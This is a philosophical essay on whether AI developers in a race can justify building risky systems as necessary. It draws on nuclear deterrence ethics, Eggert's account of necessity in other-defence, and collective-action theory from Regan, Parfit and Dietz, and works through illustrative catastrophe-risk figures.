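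Williams's other famous case seems to favour Glover. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one, the soldiers will let the rest go, and if he refuses, all twenty will die. Williams claims only that the answer is less obvious than a utilitarian would think, not that Jim should refuse. Many people conclude that Jim should shoot. But they need not side with the developer, because Jim prevents twenty deaths by causing one, whereas the developer prevents 13 points of risk by creating 8. Jim would be justified even if causing a death counted ten times as much as failing to prevent one, but the developer's case fails if causing a risk counts even twice as much as failing to prevent it.

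### Nuclear disarmament as an earlier case

During the Cold War, the United States tried to deter a Soviet nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate in kind. In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), the philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. As the philosopher James Sterba describes it, Lackey compared the expected consequences of unilateral disarmament with those of strategies he called "victory" and "détente". The United States could adopt any of these policies without Soviet agreement. An agent that judges itself by its own options can therefore conclude that it should disarm.

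Lackey's case depended on comparing two disasters. If the United States disarmed, it might suffer a one-sided nuclear attack. If it kept its weapons, there might be a two-sided nuclear war, which would kill far more people. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), Lackey recalls that deterrence could be better than disarmament on utilitarian grounds only if a two-sided war under deterrence were less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack after disarmament, and he did not believe it was.

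Gregory Kavka replied in 1983, and Lackey (1983) answered him the same year in *Disarmament Revisited*. Kavka also considered the choice from the standpoint of one nation. His later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, treats the threat of retaliation as a nation's only reliable means of preventing an attack, and therefore as necessary given that nation's own options. The two philosophers still disagreed about deterrence. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* describes the issue between supporters and opponents of deterrence as a choice between a small chance of the worse disaster and a larger chance of the milder one.

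People disagreed about how to make that choice. Suppose a disarmed United States would face a 10% chance of a one-sided attack, while deterrence carries a 2% chance of a two-sided war fifteen times as bad. If we multiply each probability by the harm, deterrence is three times as bad as disarmament. But nobody knew the real probabilities. A more cautious rule for such cases is to choose the policy that makes a disaster of any kind least likely. With these figures, that rule favours deterrence, because 2% is less than 10%. The same difficulty arises with AI whenever one option has a small chance of human extinction and another has a larger chance of something less terrible.

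McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, likewise compared policies that the United States could adopt alone. He argued that unilateral disarmament combined with non-nuclear defence would be better than the existing policy, because it would make nuclear war less likely without raising the chance of Soviet domination by much more. He deliberately did not call it the best policy, because a much smaller arsenal, just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than both. An AI developer that compares full-speed development only with quitting the field makes the mistake McMahan avoided, because it overlooks the options in between.

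McMahan also noticed that most arguments for keeping a nuclear deterrent do not depend on anything special about the country making them. Any other country could use them to justify its own arsenal, and he thought this encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. Within the arms race, each superpower kept researching for fear that the other would make a decisive discovery first. An argument that seems sound to each country can therefore help create the danger each is trying to avoid. Disarmament by both sides would prevent this, but as an essay from the Carnegie Council points out, a country that thinks this is the best solution must still decide what to do if its opponent refuses.

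Restraint by one side achieves less in AI than it would have in the nuclear case. The United States could have ruled out the greatest harm, a two-sided nuclear war, by disarming alone, though this would have increased its risk of being attacked or dominated. An AI catastrophe might need only one developer, so a developer that holds back removes the risk from its own system, but the worst outcome remains possible as long as anyone else continues.

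## Counting the options of others who share the aim

A developer that judges whether its work is necessary by its own options alone treats everyone else as part of its circumstances. This is harder to accept when someone else shares its goal and could reach it with less harm. Linda Eggert examines such cases in *Necessity and Other-Defence*, which is about people defending themselves or each other against attack. She does not discuss AI, and her view fits some AI cases much better than others.

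### Two conceptions of necessity

Suppose X can stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm on the attacker, and Y can stop the same attack by inflicting three. On what Eggert calls the *agent-centred* conception of necessity, we compare each person's acts only with that person's other possible acts. X may then inflict five units and Y may inflict three, and the requirement doesn't determine which of them should act. On the *target-centred* conception, the requirement is meant to ensure that the target suffers no more harm than it takes to stop the attack, whoever inflicts it. Only three units are necessary, so X should leave the defence to Y.

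Eggert applies the requirement to X and Y separately, rather than to the pair as one group agent, but what X may do depends partly on what Y can do. She therefore needs no theory of how a group could have options of its own.

### Why it should not matter who inflicts the harm

Eggert's main argument starts from the premise that an attacker's liability only helps to settle who should bear a harm that somebody has to bear, and is not a reason to punish him. Defensive harm has no value in itself, so there is reason to keep it as small as possible, and that reason is the same whoever inflicts it.

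She tests this on a case adapted from McMahan. Driver looks after his car and drives carefully, but a freak accident sends it towards Pedestrian, who can survive only by blowing it up with a grenade, killing Driver. McMahan thinks this is permissible, because Driver chose to take the small risk that driving involves. Eggert's *Conscientious Driver II* adds Rescuer, who can and will press a button that puts spikes across the road. The spikes would burst the car's tyres, saving Pedestrian and only injuring Driver. Killing Driver now seems clearly wrong, but the agent-centred conception still permits it, because it applies to Pedestrian's act in isolation.

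Eggert also argues that people have little control over their defensive options. Whether a victim has a weapon, or whether her attacker is easy to injure, may be pure luck. Since her own agency has so little to do with the limits on her options, there seems to be no principled reason to count only hers. This argument is weaker, because an option can be unavailable to someone for reasons she doesn't control. A woman who can't swim may have no control over that, but swimming out to a drowning child is still not one of her options. The case for the target-centred conception rests mainly on the purpose of defensive harm.

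A defence of dangerous AI has to be a lesser-evil defence, so it matters that Eggert also applies her view to harming innocent bystanders. In *Trap Door II*, Victim is standing on a trap door above a crocodile swamp, and Villain is about to pull the lever. Victim can save himself only by pushing Villain away, but Villain would then knock over a bystander, who would lose two toes to a crocodile. The push is proportionate, because Victim's life matters far more than two toes. *Trap Door III* adds Rescuer, who can easily push Villain away without hurting the bystander. Victim's push is still proportionate but no longer necessary, so he should leave the pushing to Rescuer. Eggert thinks the same may hold if Rescuer's push made a *different* bystander lose one toe. Likewise, a riskier AI project could be unnecessary even if the safer one endangered somewhat different people.

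Eggert treats wrongful reactions by others differently. Suppose Villain is about to cut off both of Victim's arms. Victim can fight her off by stabbing her, but Villain's friends will then cut off the arms of five innocent people. Eggert thinks the friends' wrongdoing should count for little in deciding whether Victim's defence is proportionate, though she says she lacks the space to defend this properly. On this view, a developer whose work provoked a rival into recklessness could largely discount the extra danger when judging proportionality. But a developer that says it aims to lower the total risk cannot ignore that danger, because it affects whether building achieves the aim.

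### The appeal to honour

Defending oneself might have a value that being rescued lacks. The philosopher Michael Robillard has argued that a victim may fight to defend her honour, even with force that cannot stop the attack. He thinks the same reason can justify her using more force than necessary when somebody else could rescue her with less.

Eggert doubts that an attack always puts the victim's honour at stake, and thinks a rescue might restore it just as well. She also distinguishes ineffective force from excessive force. If a woman strikes an attacker who is too strong for her, her blows fail only because he persists in doing wrong, and that same persistence entitles her to strike. If a rescuer is at hand, the rescuer makes her extra force unnecessary, so the attacker's persistence does not justify it. Finally, she says that if honour does count, it is an end that a defence might serve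 rather than a means of defence, so it belongs to proportionality, not necessity.

Her last reply does not fully answer the objection. If honour is one of the victim's ends, a rescue that protects only her life does not serve all her ends equally well, and this could matter to necessity too. A better reply is that honour is not worth the extra harm. A government that would rather build its own AI than depend on a safer ally's could make a similar appeal to self-reliance. Self-reliance may well have value, but the government would have to show that it is worth the added risk of killing people.

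### When the other defender may not act

In her main cases, Eggert assumes that Rescuer is able and willing to act, that acting would not demand too much of her, and that Victim knows she is willing. Eggert sometimes writes about what another person *can* do and sometimes about what that person *will* do. The difference matters because, if ability were enough, a victim would have to let himself be killed whenever a bystander could save him more gently but refused to. Eggert avoids this result by requiring victims to hold back only when the other person will step in.

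That condition brings Eggert's view closer to the own-options test. Pedestrian could do nothing and would still survive, because Rescuer will press the button, leaving Driver with an injury. The own-options test therefore also forbids the grenade if it takes Rescuer's expected conduct into account. Eggert accepts in a footnote that one could restate her view in broadly agent-centred terms.

Often the victim does not know whether anyone will help. Killing the attacker may then be unnecessary in the fact-relative sense but permissible in the evidence-relative sense, and Eggert concludes that a defender who cannot know what others will do should go by the agent-centred conception. She suggests that how sure of help the defender must be before he has to wait depends on how serious the threat to him is and how badly his defence would hurt other people. Suppose a trolley is heading towards Victim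 and would kill him, but he can divert it towards a bystander, whose leg it would break. Rescuer could stop the trolley without hurting anyone but is taking her time, and Victim thinks she will probably manage it. Eggert thinks he may divert the trolley rather than risk his life by waiting. If the trolley would only break Victim's legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, Victim may have to wait, because he would recover from his injuries and could be compensated for them.

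The catastrophe an AI developer hopes to prevent would be lethal, which favours acting at once. But its own system could cause an equally lethal catastrophe, which favours waiting for a safer project. Nobody could compensate the dead in either case. When the harms are this similar, the choice depends mostly on their probabilities and on how much extra weight the developer should give to risks it creates itself.

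### A duty to influence others

A defender can sometimes change what others will do. Eggert suggests that someone who is unsure whether a gentler rescuer will step in may have a duty to try to make that happen, unless the effort would be an unreasonable burden. She thinks such a duty is especially likely when innocent bystanders would otherwise suffer.

Eggert's example is a rogue state that threatens aggression. Country A could stop it by armed intervention, which would foreseeably kill many innocent people, and country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to act, A's intervention may be unnecessary, even though A acting alone could stop the aggression only by force. Eggert connects this with the traditional principle that war must be a last resort. She adds in a footnote that defenders may have a duty to build coalitions, and perhaps institutions, that share their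 defensive aims.

This suggestion bears directly on the claim that other AI developers will build anyway, because a developer may be able to change their minds. In the two-developer example, the risk is 20% if both build and 5% if neither does. Suppose a developer first spends some months seeking an agreement for both to hold back, and builds only if the talks fail. Suppose also that after failed talks the lost time would raise the risk to 22%. If *q* is the chance that the talks succeed, seeking an agreement is safer than building at once when

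5*q* + 22(1 − *q*) < 20,

which is true if *q* is above about 12%. The developer could therefore expect the talks to fail and still have good reason to try them first. If the delay added no risk, any chance of success would be enough. Failed talks would also give it better evidence that its rival really will build.

But an AI rival may be harder to persuade than country B, which can apply diplomatic pressure without disarming. A rival that agrees to hold back gives up what it may see as its own protection, and it will want some assurance that the developer is holding back too. Eggert's proposed duty also requires only a limited sacrifice, so a developer that has seriously tried and failed to persuade its rivals may have fulfilled it.

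### How broadly to describe the aim

Eggert's view applies only when the defenders are trying to avert the same threat. In *Trap Doors*, two victims stand on separate trap doors, and a villain is about to pull the lever on each. Rescuer can save Victim A by killing Villain A, or save Victim B by breaking Villain B's finger, but she cannot do both. The victims are equally innocent and the villains equally culpable. Eggert says necessity does not settle whom to save, because saving A and saving B are different ends. She thinks Rescuer has a reason to give each victim an equal chance, and so may toss a coin.

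In *Killing and rescuing*, Kieran Oberman (2020) defends a view on which Rescuer must save B. He describes her aim as saving *a* life, and she can do that by breaking a finger, so killing Villain A is unnecessary. He would say the same if a rescuer could either kill an attacker or drive a hiker with a snakebite to hospital, provided she had no special tie to the attacker's victim.

The description can also leave out the source of the danger. In Oberman's example, a stroke will paralyse a woman's left side unless someone gives her an injection at once. An attacker is about to inject her with a chemical that will paralyse her right side. A rescuer has time to treat the stroke or kill the attacker, but not both. If the woman does not mind which side she loses, treating the stroke would achieve everything that killing the attacker would.

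Eggert and Oberman agree that the reason to minimise killing does not depend on who does the killing, but they disagree about what can outweigh it. Oberman does not think that giving both victims an equal chance justifies killing. Eggert replies that avoiding a killing is a doubtful justification for giving Victim A no chance. Her reply is strong in *Trap Doors*, where A would die so that his would-be murderer could live, but it has no force in the stroke case, where one woman faces both threats. AI catastrophe is more like the stroke case, because an extinction-level disaster would kill much the same people whether it came from one developer's system, a rival's or an engineered virus. This is a good reason to describe the aim as preventing catastrophe without naming a source.

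A description can also be too broad. *War and poverty* (Oberman, 2017) offers a method for choosing between a narrower and a broader description of a state's aim in going to war. One asks whether the state has reason to care about the difference between them and, if so, whether that difference could be worth a war. Suppose a state wants to recover occupied territory and would like to do it courageously. Diplomacy might recover the territory without any display of courage, but courage is not worth a war, so it does not belong in the description.

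Oberman draws radical conclusions from this. Suppose a state is considering a war to protect a million foreigners from a violent regime. If it has no special tie to them, he thinks its aim should be to protect up to a million people, whoever they are and whatever endangers them. If it could protect as many by relieving poverty, the war would be unnecessary. But one applies the method from the standpoint of the state considering war, and a state may care more about recovering its own territory than a neighbour's. Oberman also accepts that relieving poverty cannot secure a country's political independence, which may itself be worth fighting for.

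### Whether AI rivals share an aim

Eggert's view applies most easily when a safer developer can do the same job. Suppose two companies both want to reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, and the total risk of catastrophe is 22% if neither builds an AI system to help. The hasty company's system alone would reduce it to 16%, the careful company's alone to 12%, and both together to 14%. Considered in isolation, the hasty company's work looks worthwhile. But if the careful company can and will build its system, the hasty company's work is unnecessary and raises the risk from 12% to 14%. The answer could change if both systems together would reduce the risk to 9%, because the careful company could not achieve that alone.

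In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build such AI safely and for everyone's benefit. This defines the aim by its outcome, whoever achieves it. The promise was still narrower than Eggert's view would suggest, because it applied only if the other project was ahead. A safer project that was behind might also achieve the aim, if the world could wait for it. According to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project. They do say that the company expects to work with governments and other AI projects to solve serious safety problems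 before going further.

Mutual restraint fits Eggert's cases less well. In those cases, one person poses the threat and others defend against it, whereas each AI rival is both a defender and a threat. If a developer builds to protect the world from its rival, a rival that holds back is more like an attacker who decides to stop than a rescuer who steps in. As in ordinary self-defence, the attacker's ability to stop does not make defence unnecessary.

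One could instead treat the rival as a fellow defender, which is reasonable if it too wants only to reduce the risk, but a fellow defender must be willing as well as able. In the two-developer example, each developer is set on building and unwilling to hold back, so Eggert's view does not make building unnecessary for either of them. On that view, they may still have a duty to change each other's minds. If each would hold back provided the other did, and both knew this, their own options would already favour restraint. Target-centred necessity is therefore not enough to establish the critics' claim that building is unnecessary because everyone *could* hold back.

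The rivals may not share an aim. Two companies that both want to prevent a catastrophe do, and it should not matter to them which one succeeds. If each wants to be first as an end in itself, their aims conflict. By Oberman's method, though, being first does not belong in the description of the aim, because it does not justify endangering billions of people, just as courage does not justify a war. A company might say it has to be first because it is the safest, but then being first is only a means of preventing catastrophe, and that reason would no longer hold if a rival were safer.

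Companies also say they want to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI (2026) makes this the first principle of its public policy agenda. Desmarais quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Rivals can share the aim that nobody should have the ring, which they cannot do if each aims only to keep it from the other. But nobody would have the ring if nobody built artificial general intelligence, so this aim alone does not make building it necessary.

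Two governments that each fear domination by the other have different aims, because each wants to protect its own political independence, the kind of end that Oberman allows a state to value for itself. So Eggert's requirement would not bind them jointly. Mutual restraint could still serve both aims, because neither government could use advanced AI to dominate the other if neither had it, but it could not serve a government's aim of dominating the other.

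Suppose each state in the earlier prisoner's dilemma still counts its rival's sole possession of advanced AI as a loss worth 30 points of catastrophe risk, but no longer values sole possession for itself. If the rival holds back, building now counts as a loss of 25 points and holding back as a loss of 5, so each state does best to hold back too. If the rival builds, building is still better, with a loss of 20 points compared with 55 for holding back. A state should therefore build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is above about 36%, compared with 80% for a developer that cares only about catastrophe. States that fear domination can still both hold back, but each needs much more confidence that the other will do so.

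Even if a government may count its own independence as part of the aim, it still has to show that the risk is proportionate. A war for independence may mainly harm the two sides fighting it, but an AI catastrophe could also kill people in countries with little stake in who wins.

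## Judging by what everyone could do together

On Eggert's view, building is unnecessary only when somebody else is both able and willing to avert the danger with less harm. Critics of the AI race usually make the stronger claim that building is unnecessary because the developers could all hold back, even if none of them is willing to now. The philosophical case for judging people by such collective options comes mostly from work on utilitarianism, where it began with a puzzle about two people and two buttons.

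### Two people, two buttons

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Donald Regan (1980) imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. If both push, the outcome is worth 10 units. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, 0. Neither can influence the other. According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if nothing else the agent could do would have better consequences. If neither pushes, each has acted rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. Yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. The two-developer example has the same structure, with holding back in place of pushing.

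Regan thinks it is obvious in some sense that Whiff and Poof should both push, but act-utilitarianism is not what makes it obvious. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff not to push either. Telling everyone to follow the plan that would be best if everyone followed it does not help, because Whiff would then push even when Poof did not, which produces the worst result.

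Regan therefore looks for an *adaptable* theory, one which guarantees that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, produce the best results they can together, given what everyone else does. He argues that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells each person to do the act that fits some description. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, adds a procedure in which each person first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves.

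The best joint plan may involve different people doing different things. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 3 if both people push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so the two do best by acting differently even though their positions are identical. AI development could be similar. If a single unhurried project would protect the world from pandemics better than either a race or a general halt, the best collective option would be for one developer to build and the other to stop.

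Derek Parfit, who had read Regan's manuscript for the publisher, thought the puzzle was mainly a problem for theorists. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argues that if Whiff and Poof know they both want the best outcome, each should predict that the other will aim for it. Even if each thought the other equally likely to push or not, pushing would be worth 5 units on average and not pushing only 3. Whiff does better to push as long as he thinks Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push. In the two-developer example, the threshold for holding back is only 20%.

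Two developers that cared only about avoiding catastrophe, agreed on the risks and knew all this about each other should therefore have little trouble stopping. If both keep building, they probably have different aims, estimate the risks differently or are wrong about each other. Parfit imagines a credible joker who has told each person that the other will choose the worse option, so that each sensibly does the same. He blames the joker for the result, not the theory. A company that exaggerates its rival's determination to race can have the same effect, even if it doesn't mean to.

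Parfit also pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. When Whiff and Poof both leave their buttons alone, they are on a lower peak, where any step that one of them takes alone leads downhill. One person can move only along a row or a column of the table of outcomes, but the two together can also change both choices at once, which moves them diagonally to the summit.

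In other cases the two are in a flat valley, where a step by only one of them changes nothing. Two AI developers would be in one if a single advanced system were as dangerous as two, so that the risk was 20% whether one or both of them built. Holding back could then never raise the risk, and it would fall to 5% if both held back. A developer that cared only about the risk should therefore hold back if there was any chance that its rival would.

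### Each acts rightly and both act wrongly

Regan wanted one theory that would guide individuals well and guarantee good results for groups. Parfit thought it was enough to apply act-utilitarianism twice, once to each individual and once to the group. The rival's conduct is part of the circumstances when a developer asks what *it* should do, but not when the two ask what *they* should do, because the conduct of both is then in question. If both build, each may be acting rightly while the two together act wrongly. Parfit explains this apparent contradiction by comparing it with strength, since people who are each weak may be strong together.

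He thought the judgement on the pair mattered little in practice. In his view, only individuals make decisions or deserve blame, so a theory meant to guide conduct need only cover what each individual should do. He was willing to drop the addition if it made no sense to treat a group as a moral agent.

Frank Jackson took the judgement on the group more seriously in his 1987 essay "Group Morality", to which Parfit says he owed a good deal. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, quotes Jackson as saying that it would be quite wrong to regard such cases as natural misfortunes, like a flood, because the people involved have *done* something wrong. Jackson's claim about the members is only that if a group act is right and the group performs it, each member's part in it is right. Each developer therefore acts rightly when both hold back, but the principle does not settle what a developer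 should do when its rival is building.

Dietz argues that groups have reasons for action, as individuals do. By a group he means any set of people who could act together by making an explicit agreement, even if they never make one. In a version of Regan's case, two industrialists each own a supply of a chemical that would reverse global warming if both released it. If only one did, the result would be far worse than global warming. Both refuse, and each would refuse whatever the other did. It seems clear that they should not both refuse, but this is hard to explain if we consider them separately, because neither could have improved matters alone. Their stubbornness may reveal bad character, but we seem to object to what they do as well as to what they are like. Saying only that it is a pity they both refused would be adequate only if the outcome were out of their control. Dietz concludes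 that the two of them together ought to release the chemical.

Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, also thinks utilitarians should recognise both kinds of reason as fundamental, because when many altruists each do their best separately, they often produce a worse result than they would as a team.

Regan's agents share an aim. When people have different aims, it can be certain that if each does what best serves their own aims, everyone's aims will be served less well than if no one did. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called such situations *each-we dilemmas*. In one of his examples, each of two parents can save either their own child from a harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it produces such results. In the definition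 that Adams (1989) quotes, this means that if everyone successfully follows the theory, the aims it gives each person are certain to be achieved less well than if no one had.

The rival states in the earlier prisoner's dilemma face an each-we dilemma, so a theory that tells each government to pursue only its own national interest is self-defeating in their case. Act-utilitarianism is not self-defeating, because it gives everyone the same aim, and Regan shows that whenever a group acts in the best way it can, every member satisfies the theory. But he objects that the members can also all satisfy it while producing a worse outcome.

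Parfit and Dietz disagree about whether it matters that a danger comes from other people. Parfit describes many torturers who each press a button that makes every victim's pain very slightly worse. A visiting nephew presses a button one day while the torturers are on holiday. The machines may already be half-primed, either because other people pressed their buttons or because lightning caused a short circuit. Parfit sees no moral difference between the two cases, because the nephew's act has the same effect in both.

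Dietz thinks there is one. He imagines somebody whose body makes enough of certain chemicals to cause painful symptoms. The person's favourite food contains the same chemicals, but eating it would not make him feel any worse. It would be very implausible to say that a friend who offers him the food wrongs him by contributing to a harm. But suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made any difference to whether he died, yet they have done something seriously wrong, because together they killed him.

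A developer that judges itself by its own options treats its rival's system as a hazard to plan around, much like lightning. That seems right when the developer is deciding what to do next. But it is incomplete as an assessment of the whole race, because people are responsible for the danger from both developers and, unlike lightning, they can agree to stop.

### Whether humanity has any options

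One objection to talking about what "humanity" could do is that humanity has no way of making decisions, so it is not an agent and has no options to choose among. On this view, an obligation on humanity would fall on something that cannot act.

Virginia Held replied to a version of this objection in 1970. She argued that a random collection of strangers can be morally responsible for failing to act together when any reasonable person could see what they should do. Her example is train passengers who watch one man strangle another when several of them could easily pull him off. If the right action is not obvious, they may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose one. Bill Wringe (2010) distinguishes between who has an obligation and who must respond to its demands. Humanity as a whole may have an obligation, but its demands are addressed to individuals, who can act.

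Stephanie Collins (2019) accepts more of the objection. In her view, only groups that can make decisions have duties of their own. When an unorganised collection of people could prevent a harm, the duties belong to its members, who may have to coordinate or set up a body that can decide. An AI company can make decisions, so it can have duties on this view, but two rival companies do not become a third agent with duties of its own just because they could reach an agreement.

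One can also reject the assumption that every option must belong to a single agent. David Estlund (2020) describes a patient who will die painlessly without an operation. To save the patient, one surgeon would have to slice and another would have to patch. If only one of them did their part, the patient would die in agony. Both plan to play golf instead. Each surgeon is right not to operate alone, but together they ought to operate. Estlund calls this a *plural requirement*, which applies to the two surgeons together but not to either one alone, and does not make them a group agent.

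Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, explain how people can together have an option that none of them has alone. A series of acts is a *joint option* for several people, roughly, if each of them can intend their part and they would succeed if they all did. Suppose two people in a rowing boat would each stop rowing as soon as the other started. Neither can move the boat forward, but they have the joint option of doing so. Similarly, Kim and Paul can together weigh more than Mark though neither does alone, and nobody infers that there is a third, heavier person. People may also each have good reason to do something that they have reason not to do together. Two grandchildren may each have good reason to visit their confused grandmother, because each knows the other is not going, although a visit from both would upset her more than a visit from neither.

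On this account, the critics need only say that the developers have a joint option of holding back, which does not commit the critics to treating humanity as an agent. This leaves open how feasible the option must be before it counts against anyone. Not everyone who believes in plural obligations would agree with the critics. Mellor and Shea report that Anne Schwenkenbecher (2021) allows that several people can hold an obligation jointly, but denies that joint obligations can diverge from the obligations of each person. On her view, the critics cannot fault the pair without faulting at least one of the developers.

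A more practical difficulty is deciding which people to consider together. Suppose a third developer will build no matter what the other two do. If those two hold back, it will build alone, at a risk of 25%, so restraint by the pair no longer leads to the safest outcome, though a plan for all three would. The collective options depend on the group chosen, and a critic who says "everyone could stop" has chosen the largest group. That choice is suitable for judging the race as a whole, but developers who are willing to stop also need to know what they should do if the others aren't.

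### The attacker who could simply stop

If everyone's options count, an attacker's options seem to count too. When a man attacks a woman with a knife, the two of them together could avoid anyone getting hurt, because he could put the knife away. By this test, hitting him to defend herself would be unnecessary, and so would almost any act of self-defence. It therefore cannot be the right test of whether she may defend herself.

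Regan's procedure avoids the result. The attacker is unwilling to co-operate, so his victim takes his conduct as given and does the best she can without him. But a rival set on building is also unwilling to co-operate. If there are no other developers, the careful developer is the only member of the co-operating group, so it again judges by its own options.

Critics can answer that the cases differ because the woman need do nothing to bring about the peaceful outcome, while the developer would have to stop building too. It is odd for a developer to describe the race as a fixed obstacle to restraint when it is one of the competitors. Two frightened people pointing guns at each other may be a better comparison. If both fire, we can fairly say that nobody had to get hurt, because both could have lowered their guns.

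This answer supports a judgement about the two gunmen together, but it does not show that either must lower his weapon while the other is about to shoot. Having to change one's own conduct is also too weak a condition by itself, since even a victim who has drawn a weapon would have to put it away once her attacker gave up. The gunmen differ from her because each one's conduct is part of the danger, as each AI developer's is.

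The answer gets weaker as one side becomes more reckless. In the earlier example of a careful developer and a careless one, the risk falls from 20% to 10% if the careless developer stops, and to 5% if the careful one stops too. The careless developer's restraint contributes ten of the 15 points. Now suppose the risk is only 5.5% if the careful developer builds alone. Its own restraint would contribute half a point, so when critics ask both to stop, almost all the improvement they seek would come from the careless developer. If the careful developer's system would also prevent enough other disasters to bring the risk down to 4%, the best joint plan would be for the careless developer to stop and the careful one to continue. The careful developer would then be in much the same position as the victim of the knife attack, except that it would still need a lesser-evil justification, because its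 system would mostly endanger people who have nothing to do with the rival.

The rival's reason for racing also matters. A rival that would build regardless of what others did is no more likely to hold back than the man with the knife, and the careful developer may plan accordingly. But a reckless company may be racing because it fears the careful one. In that case the careful developer is helping to sustain the danger, and the critics' answer still largely applies, even though the rival is far more reckless. A developer that calls its rival an aggressor therefore needs evidence of why the rival is racing, as well as of its safety record.

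### From the group to one developer

Even if the critics are right that the two developers together ought to hold back, one developer may still ask what it should do itself. Dietz quotes the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who doubts that a claim about a group is normative at all if no individual ought to have acted otherwise, or even had reason to. Dietz replies that what groups ought to do matters in itself. He adds that people who try to meet the group's standard will reach the best outcome, while people who are content to meet their individual standards may get stuck at the second best. Several philosophers have also tried to connect the group's obligation with its members' conduct, and their proposals differ considerably on what a developer should do.

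The simplest proposal is that each member should do its part no matter what. A developer would then hold back even if its rival were certain to build, and the risk would be 25%. Dietz rejects this, as Regan did, because it can lead to disaster. He also rejects Christopher Woodard's milder view that people have only *some* reason to do their part when others will not. Suppose a million people are in danger, and two rescuers will save them all if both choose one plan, save a hundred if both choose another, and save nobody if they choose differently. If the other rescuer has chosen the plan that saves a hundred, a reason to do one's part in saving the million would outweigh the reason to save the hundred, even if it were only one-thousandth as strong as the reason to save the million. In the two-developer example, joint restraint would reduce the risk by 15 points, while building reduces it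 by 5 if the rival builds. If a developer's reason to do its part were more than a third as strong as the pair's reason to hold back, then on Woodard's view it ought to hold back alone, even though this would make the world less safe.

A more plausible rule is to *do your part if enough others will do theirs*. Dietz defends a version of this rule, on which it gives a reason that other considerations can outweigh. A developer has this reason to hold back if its rival is holding back, or would do so if the developer did. If the rival will build regardless, the rule doesn't require the developer to hold back. Two developers who would each build whatever the other did can therefore both follow the rule and keep building.

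Dietz then argues that, when the group's reason is simply to make things better, the rule may never change what a member should do. If the developer's restraint would lower the risk, the developer already has its own reason to hold back, and the group's reason is the same one. If the risk would be the same whatever the developer did, the group's reason supports all the developer's options equally. A developer that cares only about the total risk therefore makes the same choice whether it judges by its own options or follows this rule.

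Dietz thinks a group's reasons not to *harm* people are different. The man shot by two people at once has a complaint against the pair that is separate from any complaint against either one, so each has an additional reason not to join in. Likewise, a developer whose rival is going to build may have a reason not to become one of two developers that together endanger everybody. But the second AI system in the example lowers the risk from 25% to 20%, whereas the second bullet helps nobody. Dietz leaves open how strong such reasons are, and whether they arise at all between people who have not agreed to act together, as rival developers usually have not. These reasons make building harder to justify but may not be strong enough to rule it out.

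Felix Pinkert (2015) proposes a more demanding standard, on which people must *be ready* to do their part. They should do what is best given how others actually behave, and they should also be disposed to do what would be best if others behaved differently. If two developers would each keep building even if the other stopped, both fail this standard. To meet it, a developer must be able to stop as well as willing. It should avoid contracts and debts that would ruin it if it paused, and it should keep looking for signs that its rival is slowing down. It may keep building in the meantime, so meeting the standard need not leave a reckless rival as the only developer.

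Two developers may both be ready to show restraint and still keep building, because each sees the other building and waits for it to stop first. They may also disagree about what form restraint should take. Parfit describes a rescue in which two people who cannot communicate must choose the same one of three plans. One plan would save nine lives, and the other two would save ten each. The rescuers do best to choose the plan that saves nine because it stands out, while nothing distinguishes the other two from each other. Developers that cannot easily negotiate might do better with a crude rule, such as a complete halt, than with one of several cleverer schemes for slowing down.

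If willing developers cannot find each other, one of them has to act first. Held's passengers may have to organise themselves, Collins holds that individuals have duties to coordinate, and Regan's procedure begins with finding out who is willing. On this approach, a developer must work to make joint action possible, which resembles the duty to influence others that Eggert suggests. It can propose terms to its rival, offer to let inspectors check that it has kept them, and support laws that would bind both companies. It can do all of this alone, so a developer that ignores these steps fails even the test it prefers, which counts only its own options. A developer that has never offered to stop also cannot treat restraint as hopeless just because its rival has never offered.

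A developer willing to do its part still has to know what that part is. In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz connects the step from collective duties to individual contributions with distributive justice. A company in the lead may think it fair for everyone to stop where they are, while a company that is behind may want time to catch up first. They could fail to reach a deal even if they agree that both should show restraint.

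If the rival is determined to build no matter what anyone says, these efforts will fail. The two are still running a risk they could have avoided together, but the rival is then mainly at fault. The developer may go on building if doing so is necessary given its own options, and proportionate.

Governments have special duties to their own citizens, which gives them a further reason to resist inferring what each member of a group ought to do from what the group ought to do. Dietz (2021), in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, argues that such duties can justify leaving a group even when one's own part decides whether the group succeeds. Suppose two people are on their way to save two strangers when one of them learns that her own child is in danger somewhere else. Dietz thinks she should save her child, although the pair ought to save the strangers. Similarly, a government might say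 that the world's governments ought to hold back but that it must build AI to protect its own people.

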